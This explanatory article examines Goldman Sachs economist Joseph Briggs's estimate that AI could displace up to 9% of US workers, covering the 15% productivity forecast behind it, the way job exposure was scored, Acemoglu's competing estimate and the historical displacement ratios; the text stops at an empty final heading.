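# Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI could displace one in 11 US workers

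## What Goldman Sachs estimated in October 2026

In a research note published on 22 October 2026, Joseph Briggs, an economist at the US investment bank Goldman Sachs, estimated that artificial intelligence could push up to 9% of US workers, or roughly one in 11, out of their jobs over the years in which companies adopt it. The estimate starts from a forecast that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15% in the US and other developed economies.

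Goldman writes such notes for its clients, and the public knows this one through press accounts. The main English account is Lichtenberg's (2026) *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, which the business magazine Fortune published the same day. Zhao (赵) wrote a fuller account in Chinese, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, for the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The main claims are the same in both accounts. If AI produces the 15% gain and technology displaces workers at the rate it has in the past, up to 9% of workers will have to leave their current jobs during the transition. Slower hiring would reduce employment by about another 3%. Briggs expects the disruption to come in bursts, because companies have historically automated and cut staff mostly when the economy slowed.

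"One in 11" describes only the 9% of workers who would lose their jobs, and the 3% is a separate figure for hiring that would not happen. In a company with 100 employees, nine would lose their jobs over the period, and the company would also leave unfilled three posts that it would otherwise have filled. Nobody would be laid off from those three posts, but the people who would have been hired, many of them perhaps just out of college, would have to look for work elsewhere.

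### Briggs and the purpose of the note

Briggs co-leads the global economics team in Goldman Sachs Research, the part of the bank that produces economic and market analysis. Investors read its notes to decide what to buy, sell or worry about, and the October note is written for them. Zhao reports that, by the note's calculation, AI users would have to spend around $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the big cloud companies and application vendors to earn the profits their share prices seem to imply. Some of that money could come from saved wages, so the number of displaced workers matters to investors partly because it bears on whether AI will be profitable.

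People who must act now can plan around the estimate in a note like this, which depends on stated assumptions, but the note doesn't commit the bank to it. In the disclaimer on its podcast interview with Briggs, Goldman warns that the opinions expressed may not reflect the firm's institutional views, and that it doesn't vouch for the accuracy or completeness of what its speakers say. "Goldman's forecast" is shorthand for an estimate by Briggs and his colleagues.

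### The 15 million and the ten years

The 9% is usually reported with two other figures, 15 million US workers and a period of ten years, but both predate the October note. They had appeared in the press by 25 June 2026, when PYMNTS published *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Briggs also gave them in an interview that Goldman recorded that month and released on 2 July as the podcast episode *How Will AI Affect Jobs?* (2026). Neither press account credits them to the October note, and Lichtenberg attributes them to Briggs's remarks in June.

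The larger figure, 15 million, is 9% of about 167 million, roughly the size of the US workforce. The ten-year period comes from an assumption about how fast firms will adopt AI. In a March 2026 article, Goldman Sachs gave Briggs's base case that wide-scale adoption would take around a decade. It seems fair to read the October figure in light of that article, since Briggs kept the same 15% productivity forecast. But that forecast covers developed economies in general, while the 15 million covers only the US.

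Briggs's wording changed slightly between June and October. In June, according to Goldman Sachs's transcript, he put the share at "around nine percent"; in October it was "up to" 9%. Lichtenberg also notes that Briggs first spoke of workers "reallocated to new positions" and later of workers "displaced". This change is less significant than it appears, because Briggs used both words within a minute or so of each other in the June interview, and explained "displaced" as people leaving their present positions "and having to find new jobs".

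### What the terms mean

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. After a 15% gain, 100 hours of work produce what used to take 115, and what used to take 100 hours takes about 87. The gain alone doesn't determine how many people lose their jobs, because a company with hours to spare can produce more, shorten the working week, leave vacancies unfilled or dismiss people, depending on its customers and the state of the economy. Productivity also changes with the business cycle and rises when a company buys more machines per worker, even without any new invention. Briggs's estimate concerns the part of the productivity gain that comes from new technology.

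Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It is much larger than the share of people who will lose their jobs, though headline writers often confuse the two. In January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong estimated that AI could automate 25% of all work hours but expected it to displace only 6–7% of jobs. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who appears on the same podcast episode as Briggs, gives one reason for such a gap. Software may be able to handle part of the check-in at a doctor's office, but anything involving medical advice requires access to private records, and a system with that access may still cost more to run than it saves.

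Adoption is the share of firms or workplaces that use AI in their regular work. Zhao reports that Goldman puts it at 23% of US establishments, but thinks this figure overstates how much work AI has taken over, because most of those establishments don't yet use it in every process where it would fit. The transition period is the years during which adoption becomes widespread.

In this estimate, a worker is displaced if she has to leave her current job because technology has reduced the need for it, even if she soon finds another. Unemployment is narrower, since US statisticians broadly count a person as unemployed only when she has no job, is available for work and has recently looked for it. A separation is any end to a job, whether by layoff, dismissal or resignation, so it includes people who resign for better pay elsewhere and were not displaced by technology.

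Displacement and unemployment are also counted differently. The unemployment rate is a stock measure, based on how many people are out of work at one moment. A flow measure counts everyone who leaves a job over a period, however briefly they stay out of work. The US Labor Department's monthly layoff figures are flows. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, about 1% of everyone on their payrolls, in a month when economists regarded layoffs as low. Most people laid off in a month like that are soon no longer counted as unemployed. Goldman's 9% is also a flow, added up over the whole transition.

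A hypothetical payroll clerk loses her job at the end of January, after her employer installs an AI system. She looks for work for four months and starts in a hospital's billing office on 1 June. A count of displaced workers includes her once, however quickly the hospital hires her.

The unemployment figures, by contrast, include Maria in four monthly counts, so she counts as a third of a person in the twelve-month average. Comparing December with the previous December, a common way to measure the annual change in unemployment, misses her because she had a job on both dates. If she had stopped looking for work in March, she would have dropped out of the unemployment count around then, even though she still had no job. Goldman likewise says that the actual unemployment figures understate displacement because some displaced workers are quickly rehired and others leave the labor force.

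In June, Briggs said that AI would displace 15 million people and that the unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point in any given year. Both can be true if the job losses are spread over the decade and most displaced workers find new work reasonably fast.

### Common misreadings

PYMNTS wrote in the headline of its June story that AI "will eliminate" 15 million US jobs. It was more careful in the story itself, which includes Briggs's expectation that AI will create new jobs over the long run, but most people would remember the headline. Briggs rejects the headline's claim, and when asked on the podcast whether he foresaw many people ending up without work, he answered "definitely not".

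Briggs bases his case on turnover in the US labor market, which by his figures creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys around 29 million. He argued that creating jobs 5% faster would be more than enough to absorb the people AI displaces. The arithmetic roughly works, since 5% of 30 million is 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over ten years. But the extra jobs may not come, or may not suit the people who need them. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist on the same episode, replied that no general law of economics makes job creation match job destruction, and that the two have matched poorly for American workers without a college degree since about 1980. Briggs's forecast that displaced workers will find new jobs is drawn from history and is separate from the 9% estimate, so a reader can accept either one and doubt the other.

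The same headline also contains a smaller error. The 15 million figure counts displacements over ten years, so a person who loses two jobs to technology in that time is counted twice. The total need not represent 15 million different people or 15 million jobs that no longer exist.

People also tend to drop the "up to" from the October figure, which is the top of a range. According to Zhao, Goldman's historical evidence puts the extra job loss at 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points for each 1% of technology-driven productivity gain, or 7.5% to 9% of workers for a 15% gain. In June, though, Briggs more or less presented 9% as the central forecast.

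The range accounts only for uncertainty about the historical ratio and holds the productivity gain fixed at 15%, so its upper end of 9% is not a worst case. If AI raised productivity by 20%, the same upper ratio would give 12%. In August 2025, Briggs and Dong published an estimate of 6–7% with a range of 3% to 14%, which is probably a better guide to the uncertainty.

Goldman's method multiplies a forecast of productivity by a ratio from past decades, and doesn't use any count of AI layoffs. The last misreading is to treat the resulting number as a measurement of job losses that have already happened. Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact*, a July article, encourages this misreading by saying the method "tracks" everyone whom employers are pushing out as they automate more tasks each quarter.

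Recorded losses are far smaller than the estimate implies. Spread evenly over ten years, 15 million displacements would come to 125,000 a month. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attribute to AI since May 2023, including around 1,200 in October 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that total with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers. Layoff announcements are a rough guide at best, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut staff because of AI without saying so. But a roughly hundredfold gap between the monthly figures is hard to explain by mislabeling alone.

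Briggs likewise wrote in an October note that employment in the US industries most exposed to AI ran about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months. Hiring for AI-related construction roughly offset the shortfall, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). In mid-November, Goldman's economists wrote in their 2027 outlook that the layoff rate had stayed historically low all year. They expected another year of the same before AI displacement began to have a larger effect, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026), and they forecast no recession for 2027. By Goldman's account, then, nearly all of the estimated displacement is still to come, and a year with few layoffs like 2026 is not evidence against the estimate.

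## Estimating how much AI will raise productivity

The 9% estimate depends on the forecast that AI will raise productivity by 15%. That forecast is based on a calculation Goldman's economists made in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4 and long before the October note. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues asked how much existing work generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) could do, and how much the economy would gain if companies used it widely.

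### Scoring jobs for exposure

The calculation starts from O*NET, a US database that breaks more than 900 occupations down into 39 kinds of work activity, such as processing information or scheduling work, and rates the importance and difficulty of each. After reviewing the literature on likely uses of AI, Hatzius and colleagues judged that it could automate 13 of these activities, up to a difficulty of 4 on O*NET's seven-point scale. Under "getting information", for example, they counted reviewing a budget (rated 4) as exposed to automation, but not studying international tax law (rated 6). They also assumed that AI could not automate occupations in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical work.

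For each remaining occupation, they averaged over the essential tasks, giving more weight to important and complex ones. The table illustrates this with a payroll clerk's job, using invented ratings. It weights each task by multiplying importance by difficulty, which is only one plausible reading of their method.

| Activity | Importance | Difficulty | Weight | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing information | 5 | 4 | 20 | Yes |
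| Documenting and recording information | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Performing administrative activities | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Checking compliance with standards | 4 | 5 | 20 | No, too difficult |
| Communicating with colleagues | 4 | 4 | 16 | No, not one of the 13 |
| Resolving conflicts | 3 | 4 | 12 | No, not one of the 13 |

The exposed activities account for 44 of the 92 points of weight, so AI could do about 48% of the clerk's work. If the difficulty limit were 5, compliance checks would count too, and exposure would rise to 70%.

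The authors assumed that AI would probably replace a job with at least 50% exposure, assist the worker at 10% to 49%, and make little difference below that. The jump from 48% to 70% therefore moves every US payroll clerk from the group AI would assist to the group it would probably replace. The authors describe the 50% cutoff as an illustrative assumption and offer no evidence for it.

A single difficulty rating for each activity is also crude. Matuschak points out in *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?* that O*NET rates "getting information" at 5.35 for a market research analyst. Taken literally, the limit of 4 excludes all of the analyst's information gathering, although some of it must be easy. AI might do the easy part and let a small team replace a large one, in which case the method underestimates exposure.

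Hatzius and colleagues weighted each occupation by the number of people in it and found that AI could automate a quarter of US work. The share was 46% in office and administrative support and 44% in legal work, but only 6% in construction. They used the 50% cutoff to put 7% of US workers in jobs AI would replace, 63% in jobs it would assist and 30% in jobs it would hardly affect.

The paper is best known for its estimate that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. The figure measures an amount of work, so three accountants who could each hand a third of their work to AI count as one full-time job, even if all three stay employed. The paper also puts exposure at 18% of work globally, which implies a total of about 1.7 billion jobs. That's only around half of the world's workers, so the calculation presumably leaves many of them out.

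### Turning exposed work into a 15% gain

To estimate productivity gains from exposure to AI, Hatzius and colleagues added up the labor saved in replaced jobs, the extra output of workers who keep their jobs, and an adjustment for displaced workers who find new jobs. To see why the adjustment is needed, suppose an economy has 100 workers who each produce one unit. If AI takes over the work of seven people, the other 93 and the software still produce 100 units, so output per worker rises by 7.5%. If the seven then find new jobs where they produce 0.9 units each, total output rises to 106.3 units, but the gain in output per worker falls to 6.3%.

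In the baseline, 7% of workers lose their jobs and most find new ones that are only slightly less productive, while partly exposed workers become more productive at about the rate found in earlier studies of companies using AI. This raises annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years, from a recent average of 1.5%. The summary gives the increase as "just under 1½" points, which fits the later figure of 15% better, because 1.4 points a year compounds to 15% over a decade and 1.5 compounds to 16%.

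The authors also note that the electric motor and the personal computer each led to a productivity boom of about this size. These two precedents make the figure plausible but don't show that AI will have the same effect. Both booms began about 20 years after the invention, when roughly half of US businesses were using it, and the authors assume that AI's ten-year boom will also start at about that level of adoption. Goldman puts AI adoption at 23% of establishments in October 2026, so the ten years in the original calculation haven't started yet.

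The paper's alternative scenarios show which assumptions matter most.

| Scenario | Share of US work exposed | Extra productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do tasks only up to difficulty 2 | 14% | 0.3 points |
| Baseline: up to difficulty 4 | 25% | 1.5 points |
| Up to difficulty 6 | 27% | 2.9 points |
| Baseline AI, but nobody loses a job | 25% | 1.2–1.3 points |
| Baseline AI, but many more people lose jobs | 25% | 2.4 points |
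| Baseline AI, adopted over 20 years | 25% | 0.7 points |
| Baseline AI, adopted over 30 years | 25% | 0.5 points |

The text and charts differ slightly, apparently because of rounding. The top of the range is 3.0 points in the text and 2.9 in the chart, and the gain without job losses is 1.2 points in the text and 1.3 in the chart. The global results are harder to reconcile. An extra 1.4 points a year for ten years would normally add about 15% to output, but the estimated eventual gain in global GDP is 7%.

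The productivity estimate depends most on how hard a task AI can do. Over ten years, 0.3 points a year adds up to about 3%, and 2.9 points to about 33%. At Goldman's upper ratio, which converts a 15% productivity gain into 9% of workers displaced, these gains would displace about 2% and 20% of workers. Raising the difficulty limit from 4 to 6 exposes only another 2% of work but nearly doubles the productivity gain. This is probably because of the 50% cutoff, since a small rise in exposure can move a whole occupation from being assisted by AI to being replaced by it.

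Slower adoption spreads the same eventual productivity gain over more years, so it would affect the timing of job losses more than their number. Goldman Sachs didn't test other assumptions about how much AI speeds up workers who keep their jobs, although estimates in the five studies it relied on ranged from 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

Most of the 15% doesn't depend on displacement. When Goldman's economists assumed that nobody would lose a job, the yearly gain fell only from 1.5 percentage points to 1.2 or 1.3. They also assumed the 7% displacement to calculate the productivity gain, whereas the 2026 estimate calculates displacement from the gain. The similarity between 7% and 9% is therefore weak evidence for either number.

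### Acemoglu's smaller estimate

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who questioned Briggs's optimism about job creation, used a similar method and got a far smaller estimate. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (*Economic Policy*, 2025), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to labor and capital combined, so it excludes gains from giving each worker more equipment.

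Acemoglu estimated the overall productivity gain using a version of Hulten's theorem, multiplying the share of tasks affected by the average cost saving on those tasks. He explained his inputs in an interview that Nathan and Grimberg (2024) published in *Gen AI*, a Goldman research report. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, but companies could profitably automate only 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments suggested an average saving of 27% on labor costs, which make up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% and by labor's share of costs gives roughly 0.7%. Acemoglu's published figure was 0.66%, which he lowered to 0.53% because some of the tasks are harder than those in the experiments. He estimated that GDP would rise by 0.9% once he included investment.

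Briggs replied in the same report. To compare the two forecasts, he multiplied his 15% by labor's 62% share of output and got a 9.2% gain in total factor productivity. The gap between that and Acemoglu's estimate is about 8.7 points, and Briggs's chart divides it up as follows:

- Acemoglu's assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating accounts for 4.3 points. Goldman's slightly higher estimate of how many tasks are exposed adds 0.3.
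- Goldman counts the gains from new tasks and from displaced workers moving into new occupations, which Acemoglu leaves out. That accounts for 2.4 points.
- Larger cost savings, and more output from workers who keep their jobs, account for the remaining 1.7.

So about half of the disagreement is over the 23%, which comes from a study of computer vision by Neil Thompson and colleagues. That figure may not apply to language models, and Briggs expects generative AI to cost very little to use once someone has built the application. He was "very sympathetic" to the argument that much automation wasn't cost-effective in 2024 and might not be within ten years, but he expected costs to fall and estimated that it would eventually save several thousand dollars per worker per year.

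The savings on each task matter less. Acemoglu excluded a study that found a 56% saving on a simple programming exercise. Briggs calculated that including it would raise the average saving to 36%. With Acemoglu's other assumptions unchanged, that would raise his productivity estimate only from 0.66% to about 0.9%.

Goldman bases its 2.4 points for new tasks and occupations on the same history that makes Briggs optimistic about job creation. Acemoglu doubts this estimate too, because the new work that technology creates depends on which technologies people choose to develop.

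The two forecasts are also closer than they look. Briggs's 9.2% is based on productivity after full adoption, while Acemoglu's 0.53% covers only ten years, although Nathan and Grimberg present both as forecasts for the next decade. Briggs expected AI to have raised US GDP by 6.1% by 2034, while Acemoglu expected 0.9%. Briggs's GDP figure is about seven times Acemoglu's, compared with 17 times for productivity. Acemoglu said that the disagreement was more about timing than about what AI could ultimately do.

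### Measured gains so far

The evidence for gains is strongest for single tasks. Besides the experiments that Acemoglu used, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports that each year of progress in the leading models cut the time needed for AI-assisted consulting, data analysis and management tasks by 8%. This result is useful because it measures improvement over time, whereas most experiments test a single tool and soon go out of date.

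Companies report large gains too. In March 2026, the Goldman economist Ronnie Walker found a median reported gain of around 30% in two specific uses of AI, but no meaningful relationship between productivity and AI adoption across the economy (Fortune, 2026). Companies with disappointing results have less reason to report them.

The two findings are compatible even if the 30% figure is accurate. If workers used AI for one hour in 25 and got 30% more done in that hour, overall output per hour would rise by only about 1.2%. Productivity varies enough between companies, and from year to year, to hide a gain that small.

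Evidence on whole firms is weaker. In the five studies behind Goldman's 2023 estimate, worker productivity grew a median of 2.6 percentage points a year faster at companies that had adopted AI, but the studies covered earlier kinds of AI, such as systems that make statistical predictions. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) also cites research linking AI use to higher productivity at German firms. That link may partly reflect good management, since well-run companies are probably quicker to adopt new technology.

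In November 2026, *Human Resources Director* reported that output per worker was rising fast in a few AI-heavy US industries while their payrolls shrank. This could be the start of a productivity boom, but output per worker also rises when a company cuts staff for other reasons and sales hold up for a while.

Goldman's researchers don't expect clear productivity gains from AI yet. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by Goldman economist Elsie Peng of how computers affected productivity across US industries. Investment in computing slightly reduced productivity for the first four years, produced statistically significant gains only after eight, and had its largest effect, about 0.6 percentage points, in year 12. If AI followed the same timetable from ChatGPT's launch in 2022, clear gains would appear around 2030 and peak around 2034.

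Peng's work explains why an important technology might not show up in the productivity data in 2026, but it also raises doubt about the size of the 15% estimate. Hatzius and colleagues cited as support a 1.5-point rise in productivity growth after the personal computer. If Peng's 0.6 points measure the same thing, computers directly explain less than half of that rise.

### Whether the 2023 assumption still holds

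Goldman has kept both figures, 25% of work and a 15% gain, despite more than three years of progress in AI. Briggs and Dong still used them in January 2026, according to *'Humans could go the way of horses'* (Edwards, 2026), and the October note also uses 15%. The wording has become a little firmer. In 2024, Briggs wrote of "as much as 15%", while Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) gives "around 15%" as the gain once companies have fully adopted AI.

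The best reason to think 15% is too low is that the difficulty limit of 4 now looks out of date. The paper's examples of tasks at difficulty 6 include studying international tax law and explaining a complex physics experiment to a general audience. AI models in 2026 can do a good deal of this, though not always reliably enough to work unsupervised. In the paper's scenarios, raising the limit to 6 increases the eventual gain from about 15% to about 33%.

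The original calculation also leaves out most physical work. Hatzius and colleagues estimate that the exposed share of US work would rise to 35% if AI worked together with robots. In his June 2026 interview with Goldman Sachs, Acemoglu called the combination of AI and robotics the biggest wildcard and estimated that physical tasks make up about half of US work.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* argues for a higher estimate by updating Acemoglu's formula. It projects that five more years of AI progress would raise productivity on each exposed task by an average of 175%. Multiplying that by 19.9% of tasks and a 57% labor share gives a gain of about 20% over ten years, about 30 times Acemoglu's result.

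Much of that difference comes from how the calculation is done. It omits Acemoglu's assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating, and including it would reduce the 20% to less than 5%. It also uses a productivity boost where Acemoglu describes a cost saving. A worker who is 175% more productive finishes a task in about 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labor. Using 64% gives an estimate of about 7% if companies automate every exposed task, or 1.7% if they automate only the profitable 23%. Better models therefore raise Acemoglu's estimate, but they bring it near Goldman's only if companies find it profitable to use AI for far more tasks than he assumed.

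The argument that organizations hold AI back mainly concerns how soon the gains will arrive. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will be transformative, but argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. They announce a new research organization to study these bottlenecks, and they mostly state their position rather than test it. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a related view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, both of which changed the economy enormously.

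Drawing on Peng's research, Goldman estimates that every dollar companies spent on computing hardware required at least $1.70 of other investment, in software, data systems and the reorganization of work, Lichtenberg reports. The industries that invested most in redesigning how people worked gained the most from computers. Spending on AI hardware is growing faster than spending on computers did at the same stage, but investment in reorganization appears to be growing more slowly. Official statistics may miss some of that investment.

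Thompson told Goldman Sachs that earlier automation followed a similar pattern. In the 1980s people identified many routine tasks that computers could take over, and companies have automated only a fraction of them. He expects large businesses to automate before small ones, and many minor uses to take a long time or never happen. Acemoglu thinks employers lack reliable, easy-to-use applications, except in programming, because programmers can write good instructions for the models and check the results.

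Goldman Sachs already assumes a slow start in its growth forecasts. It expects AI to have a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034, well below the 1.5 points in the 2023 calculation. It projects that overall US productivity growth will average about 1.7% through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s, and names faster adoption and artificial general intelligence as the main reasons it could be higher.

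The evidence suggests that 15% is more likely too low than too high as an estimate of what AI could eventually add to productivity. The timing is much harder to judge. The comparison with computers assumes that companies must reorganize before they benefit, and that people have to do the reorganizing. An AI system that could take over a whole project, including fitting itself into a company's existing software, would require less preparation. Kapoor and colleagues reject the stronger version of this idea, that superintelligence would remove such bottlenecks by itself. If they are right, the gains could easily take 20 or 30 years to arrive. If not, the gains may arrive in under ten years, and companies would have less time to create new jobs for the people they displace.

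## Turning a productivity gain into a number of displaced workers

To convert a 15% productivity gain into a number of displaced workers, Briggs estimated how many people in the US lost their jobs for each 1% that earlier technology added to productivity. He then multiplied this displacement ratio by 15. Lowering the ratio from 0.6 to 0.5 points reduces the estimate by more than two million people.

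### The two models

Briggs estimated the ratio once with a model of the whole economy and once by comparing industries. Zhao gives these results for each 1% technology-driven productivity gain:

| Effect, in percentage points | Economy-wide model | Industry model |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, at its peak | up 0.3–0.4 | up 0.3–0.4 |
| Job losses, cumulative | up 0.5–0.6 | up about 0.6 |
| Hiring | down about 0.2 | down about 0.2 |

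The rise in unemployment fades after about two years. Briggs and Dong reported a similar result for Goldman Sachs in August 2025, with an increase of 0.3 percentage points that also disappeared after two years. The job losses are a cumulative total, counted over two years according to Bu (卜) in *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝*, an account of Goldman's June report.

About 161 million Americans have jobs, a rough figure based on a workforce of 168 million, from AEI's *Goldman* (2025), and the 4.2% unemployment rate that the Miami Herald gave for June 2026. On the economy-wide ratios, if productivity rose 1%, between 800,000 and 970,000 people would lose their jobs over two years, and employers would hire about 320,000 fewer people. Unemployment would rise by only 500,000 to 670,000 people at its peak, because it counts those out of work at one time, whereas the job losses are added up over the two years.

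In the industry model, Briggs measured technology by total factor productivity, the measure that Acemoglu forecast. Economists calculate its growth by subtraction:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (labor's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

Suppose a bakery produces 5% more bread with 2% more hours of work and 3% more equipment. If labor's share is 62% and capital's is 38%, total factor productivity has grown by 5 − 1.24 − 1.14, or roughly 2.6%. Labor productivity has grown by about 3%. The difference of 0.4 points comes from the extra equipment per hour of work.

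The remaining 2.6% may reflect changes in demand as well as technology. If customers stay away for a few months, the bakery may keep its staff and ovens but bake 10% less. Its measured productivity then falls by 10%, even though its technology and the bakers' skills haven't changed, and recovers when the customers return. Economists therefore estimate how intensively firms use their equipment and workers, and subtract changes in that too. Briggs used industry data with this adjustment.

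Comparing industries makes it easier to remove the influence of national events. A rise in interest rates affects most industries in the same year, so economists can subtract the changes that industries share and study the differences that remain. But the comparison tends to miss jobs created in other industries. If better technology lets trucking companies dismiss drivers, and cheaper freight then allows shops to expand, the comparison counts the lost driving jobs but doesn't credit the new shop jobs to the technology. The two models have different weaknesses, so it's reassuring that they give similar ratios, but the second is only a partial check on the first because both draw on much the same history.

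### From 15% to 9% and 3%

Multiplying 15 by 0.5 gives 7.5% of workers, and multiplying it by 0.6 gives 9%. The 3% for slower hiring is 15 times 0.2.

Nine percent of 161 million is 14.5 million people. Briggs's 15 million is slightly higher because it is based on the whole workforce, which includes unemployed people. The 3% corresponds to about 4.8 million people.

The next table applies the same ratios to a smaller and a larger productivity gain.

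| Productivity gain | Workers displaced | Number of people | Effect of slower hiring | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5–1.8% | 2.4–2.9 million | 0.6% | 1.0 million |
| 15% | 7.5–9% | 12.1–14.5 million | 3% | 4.8 million |
| 29% | 14.5–17.4% | 23.3–28.0 million | 5.8% | 9.3 million |

The 3% and 29% figures come from the lowest and highest scenarios in Goldman's 2023 paper, without compounding. Using 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises the estimated number of displaced workers by a fifth, while using the highest productivity forecast instead of the lowest raises it roughly tenfold.

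The calculation may also mix two measures of productivity. The 15% is a gain in labor productivity, while the industry model measures technology by total factor productivity. By Briggs's 2024 conversion, the 15% corresponds to a 9.2% gain in total factor productivity. If the industry ratio of 0.6 applies to each 1% of total factor productivity, it should be multiplied by 9.2, which gives about 5.5% of workers. Briggs may well have rescaled the ratio before using it, since Zhao gives it per 1% of productivity without specifying which measure. The economy-wide ratio avoids the problem because it already refers to labor productivity, and it supports 7.5% to 9% by itself. But if the measures were mixed, the two models agree less closely than they appear to.

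### Job destruction or separations

Press accounts differ on what the 0.5 to 0.6 points measure. In June and July, PYMNTS, Bu and the Miami Herald described them as a rise in job destruction. In October, Zhao reported a rising rate of job loss in both models, but then attributed most of the decline in employment to separations, which include resignations.

Job destruction is the number of jobs lost at workplaces that shrink or close. Suppose 20 of a call center's 100 employees resign during the year. If the company replaces all 20, it has had 20 separations and destroyed no jobs. If it installs an AI system and replaces only 12, it has still had 20 separations but has destroyed eight jobs, without laying anyone off.

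Briggs most likely measured job destruction. His June figure of 29 million jobs destroyed a year is too low to be a count of separations, since the Labor Department has recently counted more than 60 million separations a year. Zhao's terms for the industry model also translate roughly as "gross job loss rate" and "job gain rate", close to the "gross job losses" and "gross job gains" in the department's statistics on growing and shrinking workplaces. She discusses separations in the part of her article about individual occupations.

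There is also an economic reason to prefer this reading. People resign less when jobs are scarce, so a technology that destroyed jobs could raise layoffs and reduce resignations at the same time, leaving total separations almost unchanged. The case for job destruction is strong but not conclusive, because Zhao pairs job losses with a hiring rate in the economy-wide model, where one would expect a job creation rate.

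If Briggs did measure job destruction, the 9% isn't exactly the share of workers who had to leave their jobs. It includes the eight call center jobs whose holders left by choice. It also misses some displaced workers. If a bank dismisses 50 tellers and hires 50 engineers at the same office, this measure counts no jobs destroyed, because the office still employs as many people. The first error raises the figure and the second lowers it, and nobody has shown that they cancel out.

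Adding the 9% and the 3% also doesn't show that employment will fall by 12%. Depending on how Briggs measured hiring, both figures could include the call center's eight unfilled posts. Both are also flows, so neither gives the fall in employment at any one time.

### How economists isolate the effect of technology

Job cuts can cause productivity gains as well as result from them. Human Resources Director calculates that output in the US information sector, which includes software, telecoms and data processing, rose by 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while employment fell by 10%. Output per job therefore rose by half, to about 19% above its earlier trend.

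Multiplying 19 by Goldman's 0.5 to 0.6 gives job losses of roughly 10% to 11%, very close to the actual decline. But this is weak evidence for Goldman's ratio, because the same figures would appear if companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut the extra jobs. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times points out that productivity began to climb in 2022, when interest rates were rising and today's AI agents didn't exist.

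To estimate a ratio from history, economists need technology shocks, which are changes in technology that the state of the economy didn't cause. Jordi Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, identified them by assuming that only technology can change labor productivity permanently. A cut in interest rates, for example, may raise productivity for a year or two because busy firms get more out of their staff, but not permanently. Galí used a statistical model of US productivity and hours worked from 1948 to 1994 to separate the permanent changes in productivity from the temporary ones, and found that hours fell after technology improved.

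Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball measured technology growth more directly in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006). They calculated it industry by industry for 1949 to 1996, correcting for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. Firms don't report effort, so the economists inferred it from hours per worker, reasoning that a company whose staff work long weeks is probably also running its machines longer and pushing people harder. They too found that firms used less labor when technology improved. Output hardly changed at first, but after several years it had risen strongly and labor use had returned to normal.

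Both results surprised economists who expected better technology to make firms expand at once. The usual explanation is that firms are slow to change their prices. For example, a furniture maker might sell 1,000 chairs a week and print a new price list once a year. If a new machine lets each employee make 10% more chairs, customers still want only 1,000 at the old price, so the company needs about 9% fewer hours of work. When it cuts its price, it sells more chairs and needs more workers again. This would explain why the effect on unemployment in Goldman's model fades after about two years. A central bank could shorten the weak period by cutting interest rates, which encourages people to spend.

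Other economists dispute the finding, partly because it depends on technical choices. Galí's main results use the quarterly change in hours. In *What Happens After a Technology Shock?* (2003), Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson instead used the level of hours per person, and found that hours rose when technology improved. Their choice was reasonable, since hours per person can't drift up or down forever. Fernald replied in *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and Contractionary Technology Improvements* (2007) that slow shifts in productivity growth, in the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, were distorting their result. Once he allowed for these shifts, he found that hours fell when technology improved.

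In *Read All About It!!*, Michelle Alexopoulos (2011) avoided these arguments by measuring technology with counts of new technology books instead of productivity figures, which reflect much besides technology. She assumed that publishers bring out manuals when a new product reaches the market. Employment rose after an increase in new titles. But an increase in manuals may also coincide with a rise in investment, which creates jobs while it lasts.

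This dispute weakens some of Goldman's ratios more than others. Galí and his critics disagree about total hours worked, and a technology can increase total employment while many individual workers lose their jobs. The 0.5 to 0.6 points of job losses could therefore be about right even if Alexopoulos is right too. In that case, the rise in unemployment and the fall in hiring would be much harder to defend, because both depend on employment weakening temporarily after technology improves.

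### Whether past ratios fit AI

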